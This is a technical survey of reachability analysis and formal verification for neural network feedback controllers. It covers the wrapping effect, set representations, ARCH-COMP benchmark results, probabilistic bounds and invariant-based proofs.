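Reachability tools avoid the growing query by working one step at a time. Li and colleagues describe the basic procedure for a system with discrete steps. The tool takes a set of states, bounds every state the closed loop can reach from it in one step, and uses the result as the next starting set. A hundred steps take about a hundred times as long as one. The drawback is that each step treats every state in the previous over-approximation as reachable, even if the system can't reach it.

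The error that comes from repeatedly enclosing a set in a simpler shape is known as the wrapping effect. Rauh, Lahme and colleagues (2023), in *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches*, illustrate it with a system that rotates every state by 45 degrees per step:

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} x_t$$

Suppose the initial set is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. After one step, the square has rotated by 45 degrees, so its corners lie on the axes, √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around it therefore reaches from −√2 to √2 in both directions. The tool keeps only this box and discards the tilted square. At the next step, it rotates the whole box and encloses the result in a new upright box, which is wider by another factor of √2. After k steps, the box is 2^(k/2) times as wide as the initial square.

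| Steps | Width of the true set | Width of the computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 |
| 20 | 2 | 2,048 |

The true set never grows. After eight steps it has made a full turn, so every state is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times too wide. After 20 steps the box is about 1,000 times too wide, and its area is about a million times too large. If this box contains any unsafe state, the tool cannot prove safety.

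Shorter steps do not solve the problem. For a rotation by an angle θ, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the factor by which the width grows per step as |cos θ| + |sin θ|. A full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees multiplies the width by 16. In 360 steps of one degree, the width grows by only 1.7% per step but by a factor of about 480 in total, because the tool encloses the set many more times.

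The same thing happens in systems that settle down. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives the example of a digital filter,

$$x_n = 1.8\,x_{n-1} - 0.9\,x_{n-2} + 0.047\,(u_n + u_{n-1} + u_{n-2})$$

where each input u lies between 9.95 and 10.05. Simulated values of x rise, oscillate for a while and settle near 14. With interval arithmetic, the range for x is 0.1 wide at step 1, 117 wide at step 10 and about 320,000 wide at step 20. By step 100, its width is about 10³³.

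The discrepancy comes from the minus sign. In the real filter, the term −0.9xₙ₋₂ partly cancels the term before it. Interval subtraction instead adds the widths of the two ranges, so the computed width follows a similar equation with +0.9 in place of −0.9. At each step, disturbances in the real filter shrink by about 5%, while the computed width grows by a factor of about 2.2. A verification tool that uses interval arithmetic can therefore make a stable closed loop appear unstable.

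The effect is measurable in tools for neural network controllers. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares the second version of NNV with a method that computes values on a fixed grid of states. Both compute the states from which the system can reach a bad set. NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's, and the ratio increased with the horizon. The grid method avoids the wrapping effect because it does not enclose a new set at every step, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

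### Sets that fit better

Rauh and colleagues point out a simple remedy for the rotating square. The tool can first multiply the matrices for all k steps and then apply the product to the initial square once, so that it encloses the set only at the end. This works when the system is linear and its matrix is known exactly, but nonlinear systems have no general equivalent. Most tools therefore replace boxes with shapes that follow the true set more closely.

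A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors gᵢ, called generators, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1:

$$\left\{\, c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_m g_m \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \,\right\}$$

The square in the example is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tool rotates it by rotating the two generators. The result is exactly the tilted square, so there is no error after any number of steps. In a real closed loop, each disturbance and each approximation adds generators. The tool has to merge some of them from time to time to limit the computation, which enlarges the set.

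Zonotopes are convex and have straight edges, but nonlinear systems can map them to curved, nonconvex sets. A polynomial zonotope can represent some of these sets because it also allows products and powers of the coefficients. For example, the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form part of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope represents this curve exactly, while any convex set containing it also includes points off the curve. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) uses these sets because a neural network's outputs over a set of inputs often form a complicated shape that a convex enclosure fits poorly.

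Taylor models similarly describe the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval for the remaining error. Because the polynomial tracks how the current state depends on the initial state, the wrapping effect acts only on the error interval. This works as long as that interval stays small. Once it is large, the method is little better than interval analysis and the errors build up quickly (*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, 2026). One countermeasure, shrink wrapping, replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one whose polynomial part absorbs the error interval.

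A tool could instead represent the reachable set exactly, but the description of the set grows. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact sets for networks with an internal memory. The complexity of these sets is proportional to the total number of unstable ReLUs over all steps, so a longer horizon causes the same kind of growth as copying the network. The method therefore also has an approximate version, in which the user limits the complexity and accepts a larger set.

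A Taylor polynomial is very accurate near the centre of a set but can be useless near the edge. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], a degree-ten Taylor polynomial gives an enclosure 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, and a higher degree makes it even wider. The degree-ten Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

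Xie and Alanwar tested both kinds of polynomial on two closed loops over 100 steps. The Taylor version's sets diverged at step 17 in one loop and step 21 in the other, while the Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps and proved the required property. However, neither loop contains a neural network, and Xie and Alanwar chose initial sets that were too large for the Taylor version but just small enough for the Chebyshev version. With neural network controllers, the widest initial set that the Chebyshev version could handle over the full horizon was 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor version's on TORA, a benchmark with an actuated cart, and 1.05 times as wide on a cruise control problem. These gains are much smaller than the single-function example suggests, because other parts of the set representation also introduce errors.

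### The link between state and action

Closed loops add another source of error. A feedback controller works because its action depends on the state, but a tool that bounds the state and the action separately loses this dependence.

In a system with one state variable x, where the policy chooses the action u = −x/2 and the next state is x + u, the state halves at every step. If x starts between −r and r, a tool that computes only a range for u finds that it lies between −r/2 and r/2. When the tool adds the two ranges, it treats u as a disturbance unrelated to x. It therefore has to allow for x = r together with u = r/2, although the policy would choose u = −r/2 there, and the computed range for the next state is −1.5r to 1.5r. After 20 steps, the computed range is about 3,300 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to about a millionth of its original width.

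Shared coefficients prevent this. If the tool writes the state as rα and the action as −rα/2, with the same α in both, their sum is exactly rα/2. For a neural network, the tool can write the action as a linear or polynomial expression in the state's coefficients plus an error term, so that only the error term is independent of the state. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) bases its method on this idea. The method gives each coefficient a permanent label, which preserves the dependence between the network and the physical system over many steps.

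*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) also uses one representation, Taylor models, for both the controller and the physical system. Its method alternates between bounding the controller's action and following the system until the next control period. The action stays constant during a control period, so the method adds it to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero.

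### Blocks of steps and backward analysis

Verifiers can also combine unrolling with step-by-step analysis. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) distinguish between concrete analysis, which encloses the reachable set in a box after every step, and symbolic analysis, which encodes a block of several steps in one mixed-integer program and computes a box only at the end. Longer blocks reduce the wrapping effect but make each program harder to solve. On a benchmark with a simplified car, the team covered the first 47 steps with four blocks of ten steps and one of seven.

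FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis to prove that a system avoids a bad set over F + B steps. It first computes the set of states reachable from the initial set at each step up to F. It then works backwards from the bad set to find the states from which the system might reach it in at most B steps. The system is safe over those F + B steps if no forward set touches the bad set and the last forward set does not overlap any backward set.

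FABRIC can also prove that the system reaches a goal. For this proof, the last forward set must lie entirely within a backward set of states from which the system is certain to reach the goal. FABRIC has to compute the backward set as an under-approximation, which may omit some of these states but includes no others.

Backward steps are harder than forward steps because the tool has to find every state that could have led to a given set, without a known region to search. Akinwande and colleagues start from a generous estimate and use each result as the search region for the next attempt. Over five backward steps, this produced sets more than 40 times smaller than an earlier tool's on the car benchmark, and more than 2,900 times smaller on a benchmark for controlling an aircraft's orientation. The combined method still used only two to five backward steps.

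They compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone, using three network sizes for each benchmark. The table gives the range of running times in seconds.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, avoiding the bad set | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2–3 | 6–9 | 10–17 |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 | 260–409 | 261–385 |
| Aircraft orientation | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 | 3,459–4,182 | 7,350–10,659 |

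On the car benchmark, FABRIC was up to about seven times as fast as forward analysis at checking a single property. But FABRIC needs a separate run for each property, while one forward analysis checks both. For both properties together, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on the car and took about twice as long on the aircraft. On TORA, it was slower for either property alone.

These savings in time are for a fixed horizon. How much they would extend the horizon depends on how the tool's running time grows with the number of steps. If it grows as steeply as it did for Aurora's packet loss property, a sevenfold speed-up adds only one or two steps. If each block of steps takes about the same time, the same speed-up could allow a horizon several times as long, provided that the sets stay small enough.

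A horizon's length in seconds is the number of steps multiplied by the length of each step. The 50 steps of the cruise control benchmark last five seconds, while eight of Pensieve's decisions cover about half a minute of video. The amount of computation needed for verification depends mainly on the number of steps, but a user needs to know how many seconds or hours the guarantee lasts. A designer can make the same number of steps cover more time by having the policy act less often, but this changes the closed loop because the policy then reacts later to anything that happens between readings.

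### Random faults and disturbances

All the guarantees so far state that no run within the bounds is unsafe. If faults occur at random, and some of them cause a failure, no such statement is true for unlimited time. Suppose that each step fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in N steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a policy fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ at each step and takes ten steps per second, about 3.5% of hour-long runs (36,000 steps) fail. About 58% of day-long runs fail, and the figure approaches 100% as runs get longer. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 hours, p would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A claim such as "the probability of failure is at most 1%" therefore has no clear meaning without a stated horizon.

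*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a method that computes upper bounds on the probability of failure. In the paper's experiments, the policy is deterministic, but each action has a 20% chance of being "sticky", meaning the system carries it out twice. From a single starting state, seven steps can unfold in at most 2⁷ = 128 ways, and a computer could add up the probabilities of the ones that end in failure. But a guarantee has to cover infinitely many starting states, so MOSAIC works with boxes of states instead.

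The method first splits each box into pieces on which the policy always picks the same action. For each piece it computes two new boxes, one for the normal outcome, with probability 0.8, and one for the sticky outcome, with probability 0.2. It repeats this until it reaches the horizon or a box that contains a failure state. The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which some transitions are random and others are open choices, in this case which piece of the box the true state lies in. MOSAIC assumes the worst choice every time, so the computed probability of failure is never too low. If the bound for a starting box is too high to be useful, the method splits the box and recomputes the bound for each part.

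Bacci and Parker tried MOSAIC on two standard control problems, keeping a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a cart. The policies had three layers of 64 neurons. The horizon was seven steps, while training runs lasted up to 1,000. The pendulum model reached about 225,000 states and took around 50 minutes, and the cart model reached about 75,000 and took around 30 minutes.

For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound was zero, meaning that no pattern of sticky actions can cause a failure within seven steps. This is a strong result for those seven steps, because about 79% of seven-step runs include at least one sticky action.

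Bacci and Parker's later paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers policies that choose their actions at random. The probability of an action can vary from state to state, even within one box, so the method labels each transition with a range of probabilities and assumes the worst values in that range. To keep the ranges narrow, it splits a set of states until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold within any of the resulting sets. Smaller thresholds give more accurate bounds but create more sets.

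The horizons were 20 steps for a bouncing ball that the policy must keep in motion, seven for a cruise control problem and six for the pendulum. These were typically the longest that the method could check within three hours. The bounds on the failure probability also depended heavily on the shapes used to enclose the states. For the ball with its larger starting region, one setting gave a bound of 0.63 with rectangles and zero with octagons, in about half an hour each. The policy was the same, so over-approximation caused the whole difference. For the cruise control problem, the bounds ranged from 0.62 after 29 minutes to 0.031 after 152 minutes.

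The cruise control result also shows how much a probability can depend on the horizon. The lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s, the initial gap is 3 to 10 metres, and the ego car starts at 26 to 32 m/s and can brake at only 1 m/s². In the worst case, the gap is 3 metres and the ego car is 4 m/s faster. Even if it brakes fully from the start, it would need to close 8 metres before slowing to the lead car's speed, so it would hit the lead car after about 0.84 seconds. No policy can prevent this collision, so the bound of 0.031 can hold for every starting state only if the seven steps end before the collision.

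## How large the verified ranges and horizons are in practice

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that includes the cruise control benchmark, gives the broadest comparison of closed-loop verifiers. Four tools entered its 2026 category for neural network controllers. CORA encloses states in polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physical system and zonotopes for the network, while CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the linear bounds of alpha-beta-CROWN. immrax uses intervals or polytopes. The organisers ran all four on one server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

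### The 2026 benchmarks

The competition has 12 benchmarks. Some have several controllers or starting conditions, which makes 23 problems in total. The table describes 11 of them, using Sasaki and colleagues' definitions. The widths are in each benchmark's own units, with angles in radians.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Width of the initial box | Horizon | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
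| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 3 layers | 0.1 in each variable | 20 s | 20 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 5 s | 10 |
| Simplified car | 4 | 1 × 500 | Position 0.05, heading 0.01, speed 0.01 | 10 s | 50 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | Angle 0.175, angular velocity 0.2 | 1 s | 20 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | – | 0.3 in each variable | 1 s | 20 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | – | 0.3 in each variable | 0.4 s | 20 |
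| Airplane | 12 | – | 1 in six variables, 0 in six | 2 s | 20 |
| Attitude control of a rotating body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.01 in each variable | 3 s | 30 |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.8 in six variables, 0 in six | 5 s | 50 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Positions 36, velocities 0.56 | 40 s | 40 |
| CartPole (pole on a cart) | 4 | – | Positions and angles 0.2, their rates 0.1 | 10 s | 500 |

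A dash means the benchmark's definition gives no size. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

Most of the boxes are tiny compared with the range in which such a machine would operate. If the car's units are metres and seconds, it starts inside a square five centimetres wide, with its heading known to within about 0.6 degrees and its speed to within a centimetre per second. Covering a ten-metre square, all headings and speeds up to 2 m/s would take about five billion boxes of this size. At the fastest tool's seven seconds per box, verifying them all would take the server about 1,100 years.

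The quadrotor's box has no width in half of its dimensions, though it looks much larger. The drone's starting position and velocity can vary, but its tilt, heading and rotation rates all start at exactly zero, so a proof for this box doesn't cover a drone that starts out tilted by a tenth of a degree.

The next table gives each tool's verdict and running time. A dash here means that the team reported no result.

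| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | Proved, 9.0 s | Proved, 2.9 s | – | Proved, 66 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | Proved, 4.7 s | Proved, 7.1 s | Proved, 0.04 s | Proved, 0.15 s |
| Simplified car | Proved, 8.0 s | Proved, 10.5 s | – | Proved, 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Falsified, 0.03 s | Proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Unknown, 5.6 s | Proved, 67 s | – | Proved, 825 s |
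| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Falsified, 5.6 s | Falsified, 1.2 s | – | Falsified, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | Falsified, 6.8 s | Falsified, 6.1 s | – | Falsified, 1.9 s |
| Attitude control | Proved, 5.2 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Falsified, 0.9 s | Proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Unknown (smaller box proved, 9.5 s) |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown, 95 s | – | – | Unknown (smaller box proved, 7.5 s) |
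| CartPole | Smaller box proved, 227 s | Unknown, 6.5 s | – | – |

At least one of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property in 14 of the 23 problems and falsified it in seven. Five of those seven come from VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system. No tool settled the other two problems, spacecraft docking and CartPole, on the full box.

### Falsified and unknown results

A "falsified" result means that the policy itself fails, so better verification would not change it. These results usually come quickly. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the property, it recomputes that run with reachability analysis because ordinary simulation is not sound. In the airplane benchmark, a run from the upper corner of the box drifts too far sideways within seven control periods (0.7 seconds).

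An "unknown" result, by contrast, reflects a limit of the tool. CORA returned "unknown" for the "less robust" double pendulum after 5.6 seconds, although the policy does satisfy the property. CROWN-Reach proved this in 67 seconds by splitting the same box of initial states into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in about 14 minutes with 72 pieces.

On the quadrotor, CORA proved the property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a box with 1% of the full width in each of the six variables that vary, which is a trillionth of the volume. Whether a result is "unknown" therefore depends on the tool and its settings as well as on the problem. Most of the unknown results came within seconds, so in those cases the tools had not run out of time.

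The falsified results from immrax are for a version of the closed loop in which the policy acts continuously. In the single pendulum benchmark, the policy acts every 0.05 seconds and must bring the pendulum's angle below 1 radian within half a second. Under continuous control, a run from the upper corner of the box misses this deadline. The other tools' proofs can still be correct, but the policy evidently has little margin. The attitude control verdict is less clear because Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in their results table but describe a successful proof in the text.

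### Spacecraft docking and CartPole

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

$$\sqrt{\dot{s}_x^2 + \dot{s}_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}, \qquad n = 0.001027$$

The spacecraft's position relative to the other spacecraft is (s_x, s_y). Both coordinates start between 70 and 106 m, and each velocity component starts between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

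CORA's simulations of the docking system look stable, but its computed reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach also failed on the full four-dimensional box. It succeeded when its developers halved both velocity ranges, which reduced the box to a quarter of its volume. CROWN-Reach and immrax have no docking result.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The small margin between the starting speeds and that limit may be another reason. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest allowed start is 0.396 m/s, so an over-approximation that overstates the speed there by 2% already overlaps the forbidden region. Halving the velocity ranges lowers the fastest start to 0.198 m/s, which leaves much more room for error.

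Even a proof for the full box would cover only a small part of the manoeuvre. The spacecraft starts 99 to 150 metres from its target and, if it obeys the speed limit, travels at most about 20 metres in 40 seconds.

CartPole is hard because the policy acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 calls to the network. The property requires the pole to be almost upright and still, and the cart to be within a millimetre of the centre, from second 8 to second 10. CORA proved this only after its developers cut the radius of the box of starting states to 40% in each dimension, which left 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the full box, and the other two teams reported no result.

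One tool, GoTube, has given a positive answer for the full CartPole box, but it is not sound. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes its results in that year's competition. GoTube is a statistical tool that solves optimisation problems to find an enclosure of all the runs at each time. It avoids the wrapping effect because it does not build each enclosure from the previous one, but the enclosure contains every run only with a chosen confidence, which was 90% in the competition. GoTube took 40 seconds on CartPole. On docking, it too succeeded only after halving the radius of the initial box.

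### Changes since 2019

The first edition, in 2019, had three tools and five benchmarks, and the tools verified fewer than two each on average. The number of benchmarks grew to ten by 2022 and has been twelve since 2024, and the tools now settle most of them.

The tools have also become faster. JuliaReach took 34 minutes on TORA with the ReLU controller in 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*) and 66 seconds in 2026, with the initial box split into 240 pieces both times. Some of this gain comes from different settings, since the developers now use lower-order polynomials and a much looser error tolerance. The hardware also differs, because teams used their own computers in 2022.

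Progress has slowed since the organisers settled on the current 12 benchmarks. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, found that the returning tools had verified only one more problem than in 2024, a navigation task that CORA solved. In 2026 the verdicts were essentially the same. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster. On the double pendulum, for example, its time fell from 40 minutes to 14. It had taken 25 minutes in 2024, so part of this improvement reversed a slowdown that its developers attribute to changes in the Julia compiler.

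The size of the verified problems has grown much less than the speed of the tools:

| Measure | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most state variables in a benchmark | 12 | 12 |
| Longest proof on a full initial box, in steps | 50 | 50 |
| Longest proof on a full initial box, in seconds | 20 | 20 |
| Docking box proved by JuliaReach | Positions 2 m wide, velocities 0.02 m/s wide | Positions 36 m wide, velocities 0.28 m/s wide |

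With CartPole, the largest number of steps in any benchmark rose from 50 to 500, but no sound tool has verified CartPole over the full box of initial states. Networks have stayed small, with a limit of a thousand neurons in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

The docking box is the clearest case of a larger range. The box that JuliaReach can handle grew about 63,500-fold in volume between 2022 and 2024 and has not changed since.

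Counting verified benchmarks would overstate the progress, because the organisers made some of the properties easier to prove. In 2022 the single pendulum's initial angle could be as large as 1.2 radians, and tools quickly found a run from the upper corner of the initial range that violated the property. By 2024 the organisers had lowered the upper limit to 1.175 radians, which made the property provable. They also widened the allowed range for the "less robust" double pendulum from between −1 and 1.7 to between −1.7 and 2, which made another falsified property provable.

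These changes make the benchmarks harder for verifiers, which must now prove the property over the whole box instead of finding one counterexample. But the earlier properties were false, so the new "proved" verdicts don't mean that a tool overcame a limitation it had in 2022.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

The benchmarks come from discussions on an online forum that anyone can join, and the developers of the competing tools co-write the yearly reports. Sasaki and colleagues state that choosing the benchmarks involved compromises that may favour some tools, and that the competition does not aim to rank the tools.

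Developers also tune their tools to each problem, often choosing the order of the polynomials and the number of pieces separately for each benchmark. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed an additional comparison on unseen problems without such tuning, but in 2026 teams were still tuning their tools for benchmarks they had known for two years. A "proved" verdict therefore shows that an expert can verify a particular policy with a particular tool, but it is weak evidence about what an engineer could achieve with a new policy.

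Success rates are even less informative, because teams don't have to report every problem. The immrax team lists six problems, with a definite answer for each, while CORA's developers list all 23, including their failures. The failures are more useful evidence, because if the developers cannot verify docking or CartPole after years of tuning, other users will probably struggle with similar systems.

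The benchmarks also differ from typical uses of reinforcement learning. Their definitions mention such training only for the docking and navigation policies. Several other networks learned to imitate a conventional controller. No policy has more than 12 inputs, and none processes camera images.

### Single calls and larger systems

VNN-COMP, a separate yearly competition, covers properties of single network calls. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyse some networks in isolation that are larger than any in ARCH-COMP. They suggest that the repeated interaction between network and environment may be what makes closed loops harder to verify.

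*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that runs on a graphics processor and has computed reachable sets for much larger physical systems. The number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model grows rapidly with the number of state variables. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, a few quadratic ones, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of variables. This fixed format also lets the processor handle many sets at once.

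The largest DiffReach example is a group of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, coupled by spring-like forces. The initial positions and velocities vary by 0.05, and the run lasts 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, or two seconds. DiffReach computed the reachable sets in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. For the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 simulated runs. The true overestimate may be smaller, because simulations can miss extreme states.

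A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder to bound. After 100 steps, or one second, the computed range for the tip of the arm was 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the simulated one. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the ratio to about 1.5, and the computation still took less than 0.4 seconds.

These two experiments measure how tight the sets are and do not prove a safety property. They provide evidence of how large a physical system the method can follow, but not of how large a policy it can verify.

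Shen and Chou also tested longer horizons, using a single quadrotor with a neural network controller. At the original horizon, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of the simulated ones. At five times that horizon, the ratio rose to 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the initial ranges of the quadrotor's three orientation angles into eight pieces in total lowered the ratio to 6.2, but 24% of the runs still had infinite sets.

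## Guarantees without a time limit

Bounded model checking and reachability analysis follow the closed loop forward step by step, so their guarantees cover only the steps analyzed. We can remove this limit by finding a set of safe states that the closed loop never leaves. The argument for one step then applies to every later step.

### Returning to the starting set

Suppose a tool proves that the closed loop stays safe for T steps from every state in the initial set X₀, and that the state is back in X₀ after those T steps. The same proof then covers the next T steps, and so on indefinitely. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses the case T = 1. If every state in a set I moves to a state in I at the next step, every run that starts in I stays there forever, so I is an invariant. If I also contains no bad state, all these runs are safe.

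In the earlier example of a system that rotates every state by 45 degrees per step, the first step moves the corners of the initial square outside it. After two steps, the square has turned 90 degrees and covers its original area exactly. The guarantee therefore repeats forever if the tilted square in between is also safe. A tool that draws a new upright box at every step would not detect this repetition.

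Boxes of states rarely map into themselves. For example, a box might allow positions up to 10 metres and speeds up to 1 m/s. If the machine's position grows by speed times step length, a state at both upper limits moves past 10 metres at the next step, whatever the policy does. A usable invariant has to exclude such corners by allowing high speeds only at a distance from the position limit.

Song and colleagues therefore look for invariants with curved sides. They use an invertible neural network to map each state to a point in a second space of the same dimension and back. They fix a cube in the second space and train this network, not the policy, until sample runs that start in the cube stay inside it. Then they use alpha-beta-CROWN to try to prove that one step of the closed loop maps the whole cube into itself. If the proof succeeds, the corresponding curved set in the original space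 is also an invariant, because the invertible network only changes the states' coordinates.

The method found a proved invariant for each of the 45 test systems, whose neural controllers were fixed in advance. The baseline found none, but Song and colleagues had adapted it from a method for a different but related problem.

These invariants hold for a discrete-time model. The physical system can briefly leave the set between time steps, so a proof about that system must also bound how far it can stray within one control period. Song and colleagues suggest ignoring these departures when the period is short enough, which is an approximation rather than a proof.

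### Template polyhedra

A tool can also build an invariant outwards from the initial set. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, presented the first method of this kind for neural networks that control dynamical systems. Their tool computes over-approximations X₁, X₂ and so on of the states after each step. It stops with a proof at step k if

$$X_k \subseteq X_0 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (X_0 \cup \dots \cup X_k) \cap B = \emptyset$$

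The condition on the left makes the union of X₀ to Xₖ₋₁ an invariant, because a state in any of these sets moves into the next one, and the union already contains Xₖ. The condition on the right ensures that the union contains no bad states. If a computed set intersects B, the result is inconclusive, and if the sets keep adding new states, the procedure runs forever.

Success depends on the shape of the sets. Bacci and colleagues use template polyhedra, for which the user chooses a list of directions δ₁ to δₘ in advance. For each direction, the tool solves mixed-integer programs to find the largest value ρᵢ that δᵢ · x can take after the next step. The enclosure is then

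$$\{\,x : \delta_i \cdot x \le \rho_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m\,\}$$

Directions that each involve one variable give rectangles. Adding the sums and differences of pairs of variables gives octagons. A template can also omit a direction, which leaves the set unbounded in that direction.

Their cruise control problem again has a lead car at constant speed, and a policy that either accelerates or brakes the ego car at 1 m/s². A state is bad if the gap has shrunk to zero. With rectangles, the tool bounds each car's position separately and loses the relation between the two positions. The computed range for the gap soon includes zero, although the real gap does not reach zero.

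Octagons bound the difference between the two cars' positions, so they don't contain any bad states. But they also bound each car's absolute position. Because both cars keep driving, each new octagon lies further along the road than all the earlier ones, and the tool never finds a repetition.

The template that worked includes the gap between the cars, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the ego car's acceleration, but not the cars' positions on the road. Once the gap and the speeds stop taking new values, the tool has found an invariant.

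Bacci and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the bouncing ball. They allowed 300 seconds per proof.

| Problem | State variables | Template | Policies proved safe | Average step at which the invariant closed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact readings | 6 | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
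| Cruise control, readings off by up to 0.05 | 6 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

For cruise control, the tool had to follow the closed loop for 467 steps on average, about nine times as many as in the longest proof on a full initial box in the 2026 competition. It could do so partly because the sets had to be safe and to repeat, but did not have to be tight.

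The number of policies proved safe fell from 20 to 5 under a small reading error. These figures count only proofs that finished in time, so some of the other 17 policies may be safe even though the tool could not show it. Bacci and colleagues nevertheless interpret the fall as a loss of safety.

The starting region given in the paper also cannot be exactly the one used in the cruise control proofs. It includes a state where the ego car is 30 metres behind the lead car and travelling 8 m/s faster. Even under full braking, the ego car closes 8²/2 = 32 metres before the speeds match, so it crashes from that state under every policy.

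The cart-pole proofs establish less than the competition's CartPole benchmark requires. Bacci and colleagues proved that their policies keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright forever, but they removed the limits on the cart's position and left the position out of the template. The cart may therefore roll away without end, which the competition does not allow.

Rectangular and octagonal templates failed on every cruise control and cart-pole policy. Bacci and colleagues designed the successful templates by hand, although one template then worked for many policies.

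### k-induction

Bounded model checking looks at runs that begin in an initial state. k-induction drops this requirement and considers sequences of k states that begin anywhere. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added it to whiRL, the tool from the Aurora and Pensieve studies, and named the result whiRL 2.0. For a liveness property with good states G, the tool tries to solve

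$$\exists\, x_1,\dots,x_k:\quad \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \neg G(x_i)$$

If the query finds no sequence of k consecutive states without a good one, every infinite run keeps returning to good states. For a safety property, the query is for a sequence of k states that ends in a bad one. If none exists, a bad state could occur only among the first k − 1 states of a run, which bounded model checking covers.

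A solution to the k-induction query does not refute the property, because the sequence may begin in a state that the real system never reaches. whiRL 2.0 therefore alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, raising k after each inconclusive round. It stops when bounded model checking finds a real violation, k-induction proves the property, or time runs out.

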